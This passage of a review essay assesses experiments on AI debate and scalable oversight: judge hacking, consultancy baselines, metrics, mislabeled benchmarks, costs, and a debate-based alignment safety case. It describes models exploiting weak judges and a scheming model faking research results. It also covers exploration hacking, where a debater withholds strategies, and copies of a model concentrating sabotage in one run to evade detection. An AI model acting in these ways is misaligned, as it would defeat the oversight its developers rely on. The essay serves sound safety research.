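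Kenton and colleagues say judge hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang questions whether this gap matters, rather than the judge's own ability. In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. How badly a judge was eventually fooled was related to how well it could initially tell right solutions from wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it had no critics and only 12 pairings of small models, and the judge was at least as large as the model in nearly all of them. If Wang is right, developers would gain more from improving the judge than from keeping it close in ability to the debaters.

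The two studies also agree on more than their headline results suggest. In both, debate with a weak judge produced a more accurate proposer than training with that judge alone, and an unrestricted critic learned to win by exploiting the judge. Neither study varied the word limit, problem difficulty and judge quality separately, so their relative importance is still unknown.

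## What these experiments can and cannot show

Researchers proposed debate and factored cognition for questions whose answers nobody can check, but an experimenter has to know the right answers to find out whether a scheme works. The usual solution is sandwiching, in which the experimenter picks a task that a model does better than the judge but worse than an expert, and tests whether the scheme brings the judge up to the expert's level. Experimenters often create the gap between judge and expert by hiding a story from the judge, as Julian Michael explained in his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, because anyone who has read the story can serve as the expert. Such tests involve many design choices, some of which can reverse the result.

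### What to compare a debate with

Most debate studies use a consultancy in which the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael calls this setup a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on people's ratings. The Google DeepMind team more narrowly calls it the worst case of RLHF, where raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

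As Recchia and colleagues note, this baseline gets worse as advisers get stronger. Debate's lead over it can therefore grow even if judges learn nothing more from debates. Michael mentions one AI judge that believed its adviser about 90% of the time.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes an alternative in which the adviser picks its own side. Roger argues that this can work even if the model might be scheming, as long as developers train it to be as convincing as possible.

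The conclusion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* depended on which baseline debate was compared with. Debate beat assigned consultancy everywhere, but lost to open consultancy on the hidden-article tasks. For the open consultancy results, the team ran no new sessions and kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer was also the adviser's own choice. The adviser's choice was right 88% of the time on the hidden-article tasks and 84% of the time on text-only tasks with nothing hidden.

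Suppose judges are right 75% of the time after a debate, and always believe an adviser who works alone. If the adviser is assigned a side, and that side is correct half the time, judges who rely on the adviser are right 50% of the time, 25 points less than with debate. If the adviser chooses the side and is right 84% of the time, those judges are also right 84% of the time, 9 points more than with debate.

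Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, does well only as long as the model is usually right, so it isn't always the better baseline. In the discussion of the Google DeepMind study, Roger said he sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. He wanted to know whether an adviser trained to convince would start arguing for answers it thinks are wrong because they are easier to defend. A stricter test would add a small reward for bad answers, to see whether the adviser's honesty had just been luck. Until someone runs these tests, assigned consultancy is the more relevant comparison for a model that may be deceptive, and open consultancy for one that only makes mistakes.

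A simpler baseline is the judge working alone. The Google DeepMind team says that strong evidence for debate would be judges doing significantly better with debate than alone or, on tasks where they can't see the article, doing as well as a judge who can read it. The team found neither result.

### Which accuracy to count

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure and instead proposes the agent score difference, which measures how strongly a scheme rewards truth over deception.

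A less accurate judge can give a model a much better reason to tell the truth. In an invented example, a model gives right answers 95% of the time. One judge accepts 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, so about 86% of its verdicts are correct. Another accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so only about 62% of its verdicts are correct. But the first judge is just 5 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, while the second is 50 points more likely.

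Even for the judge's verdicts alone, the size of an effect depends on the metric. On mathematics with the larger Qwen models, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points on macro-F1, by 6.3 points when they averaged the judge's accuracy on right solutions with its accuracy on wrong ones, and by 2.5 points in plain accuracy.

An average can also hide opposite effects. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief, consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75%, but when they gave it a false one, consultancy raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%. Debate had the opposite effects, but they were smaller. A developer who saw only the combined figures might conclude that neither method affects accuracy much.

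### Whether to train the judge

The judge in the 2018 digit game learned from randomly chosen pixels and never adapted to players who chose pixels on purpose. In a later version of the game, researchers divided each image into 36 squares and showed the judge four of them. They used three image datasets, each in original and altered form, and compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser picked all four squares.

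Debate produced right answers 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than consultancy when the judge never adapted and the players searched as hard as they could. The researchers then trained the judges on the evidence from each game. On the handwritten digits, with a judge that also saw the adviser's answer, consultancy reached 94.4% accuracy and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. No form of debate clearly beat consultancy on the other images either.

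The researchers concluded that the opponent had mostly kept the adviser from using rare combinations of squares that fooled an unprepared judge. Averaging the untrained judge's guesses over random squares worked almost as well as debate.

A trained judge tests the theory better, because the theory assumes a judge limited only by time. But people have biases that training may not remove, so an untrained judge may be closer to real use. The game also has no arguments, which a judge short of time would need most. In text debates, training the judge has sometimes helped debate, as it did with GPT-3.5.

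### Running out of good questions

Elasky and colleagues abandoned three collections of problems, BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math, because the correctness labels were too often wrong. They dropped four more, ZebraLogic, ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves and HumanEval+, because their models already scored as high as the labels allowed. They kept a set of olympiad problems only after correcting many of its labels.

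Wrong labels distort the results more as models improve. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 problems, but the official answer is wrong for five of those 95. Ten solutions then count as wrong, though five of them are right. A judge that assessed every solution correctly would appear to catch only half of the errors.

Choosing problems that a strong model seems to fail leaves more room for improvement, but it may also select mislabeled problems. Arcadia Alignment first used problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved less than 60% of the time. It then repeated the analysis on 30 randomly chosen problems that the model solved sometimes but not always, and found similar trends.

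Irving and Askell partly foresaw this difficulty. They pointed out that experimenters must know the answers to their own questions, but did not predict that models would become good enough for errors in the answer key to far outnumber the models' own.

The remaining collections consist mostly of programs, puzzles and mathematics. Elasky and colleagues are unsure whether their results will carry over to less clear-cut work such as designing experiments.

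### The price of a game tree

Costs rise quickly as rounds are added. For each question, Arcadia Alignment built a tree of solutions, critiques and replies that cost about $500 to write and $3 to judge. At that rate, the 28 questions cost around $14,000. Another round with 20 responses to each of a tree's 50,000 replies would add a million calls and bring the cost to roughly $10,000 a question, even if longer transcripts cost no more to process.

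Arcadia Alignment's choices to save money affected what its experiment measured. It turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic often claimed several flaws that didn't exist before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. The judge also gave its verdict without reasoning first, although a judge used in real training would probably reason.

### A significant gain or a reliable judge

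Barnes thinks experimenters should set a higher standard. In the 2025 discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, she favoured experiments with well-trained human judges who engage deeply with the arguments. She would ask "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability" rather than whether debate beat a baseline by a significant margin. She objected that the second question takes many debates to answer, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said he had recently made the same point about high standards to Pfau.

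An experimenter needs about 350 debates and 350 consultancies to have a good chance of detecting an improvement in judges' accuracy from 60% to 70%. If each session took an hour, that would be about 1,750 hours of work for the judges, debaters and advisers combined. Far fewer sessions can show that judges are probably missing a demanding target. If the target is 90% accuracy and judges get only six of the first ten debates right, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because judges who met the target would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

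Showing that judges meet a high accuracy target takes many trials. They would need 29 correct verdicts in a row before an experimenter could be 95% confident that their accuracy was above 90%, and about 300 for the same confidence that it was above 99%.

A statistically significant gain can also leave a judge too unreliable to depend on. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate clearly beat consultancy, but judges were still wrong about 30% of the time. Two effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In Carro and colleagues' study, the Claude judge with no assigned belief lost 7.8 points after consultancy (p = 0.041) and 6.3 after debate (p = 0.068).

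High accuracy after a debate doesn't show that the debate helped the judges. Judges who are right 95% of the time after a debate might have been right 94% of the time alone, especially if they are as well trained as Barnes wants. Michael argues that researchers who want to know whether debate works should therefore compare it with a baseline.

Training may also tolerate an unreliable judge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors to average out during training, so only systematic errors would be a concern.

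Barnes's standard is better for deciding whether to rely on debate, because debate can beat a weak baseline even if the judge is often fooled. Her kind of experiment is also more likely to reveal obfuscated arguments, which take skill and space to build. Deciding whether debate is worth the effort still requires a baseline. An experiment could apply her standard and include a baseline by having the same trained judges also answer comparable questions alone.

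Some critics worry that partial success could do harm. One commenter on the Google DeepMind study argued that methods like debate might make developers confident enough to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A defender replied that safety work in other fields, such as adding seat belts to cars, had reduced risk even though people gave little thought to this effect. The commenter agreed about other fields but thought AI was too different for the comparison to be very informative.

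### Reading a failed trial

When a trial fails, the scheme may be bad, the experimenters may have tried a bad version of it, or the participants may not have been good enough. The best way to tell which is to change one of these and keep the others the same.

Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4, so GPT-4's failure was weak evidence against debate itself. Barnes and colleagues changed the rules of debate, which helped with ambiguity but not with obfuscated arguments. Obfuscated arguments are therefore more serious evidence against debate, and more capable debaters might only make this problem worse.

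Michael said in 2024 that models weren't yet very good at debating or judging, and he expected debate to need the kind of investment that developers had already made in RLHF. He may be right, but supporters can give this explanation after any failure, as they did after Ought's trials. The claim is easier to test if they predict what should improve as models get better. In the Google DeepMind study, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate when an article was hidden from the judge, but made much less difference when nothing was hidden.

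Arcadia Alignment screens oversight schemes on easy tasks, where software can check the answers. If training by debate doesn't help on these tasks, the group thinks it almost certainly won't help on tasks where the answers can't be checked. Success on the easy tasks is much weaker evidence that a scheme will work on harder ones, since it may work on programs and fail on research plans.

### What a developer would have to show

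A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues wrote a sketch of one to find out what debate would have to achieve. They imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman model for AI research. A copy of the model works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The developers train the model by debate and have to defend four claims:

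| Claim | Evidence needed | What debate experiments offer |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the game well | Proof that good play is feasible, signs that training has levelled off, and assurance that the model isn't avoiding winning strategies | Some training runs have levelled off, but the assurance is missing |
| Playing well means answering correctly, apart from a small share of errors | Proof that debate matches a full examination of the arguments, and evidence that such an examination finds the truth | Many results on judges, but little on deep debates |
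| The error rate stays low in use | A working system for continued training | Almost nothing |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Almost nothing, since this depends on how the company uses the model |

The missing assurance in the first row concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. One of their ideas is to estimate how much reward a debater should be able to find by taking the best of many attempts by a trusted model.

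The nearest thing to a test so far is Kenton and colleagues' mild one, in which they told a proposer to hide mistakes.

The second claim takes two steps to establish, because nobody can check the model's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that expands every argument and counterargument and has human judges, or a model imitating them, decide every branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are mostly true even with small deviations. The experiments with human judges help with the second step, and the physics debates showed how obfuscated arguments could make the first fail. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that small errors would leave the conclusions unchanged. They also point out that prover-estimator debate, the protocol they have in mind, lets a debater define a term differently in different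 subclaims. Cross-examination prevents this, so they hope to combine it with prover-estimator debate.

To support the third claim, developers keep judging the model's actions by debate and retraining it. If one bad action can do at most $1,000 of damage and the model takes 50 actions between updates, it can do at most $50,000 of damage before the next update. This approach doesn't work where a single action could be catastrophic.

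The fourth claim then depends on how many bad actions occur in a single run. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average run would have ten. But if the model could concentrate its bad actions in one run in five, that run would have 50 and the average would still be 1%. The argument therefore requires keeping the runs from coordinating. Resetting the data centre helps, but Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

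As a further check, the developers use a paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each of five debates had an independent 20% chance of missing a false paper, all five would miss it about 0.03% of the time. That rate could be higher if the judges shared a blind spot.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument is "not strong with current techniques". Even a complete version would mainly show that the model gives correct answers, and they leave open how far correct answers ensure good behaviour. Michael doubts that truthfulness is enough, because a judge can check whether a model followed an instruction without knowing what the person who gave it really wanted.

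*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Those industries use a safety case to guide work on hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases have tended to justify a finished system at release. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which starts with how developers train the model and identifies missing research before anyone has built the system.
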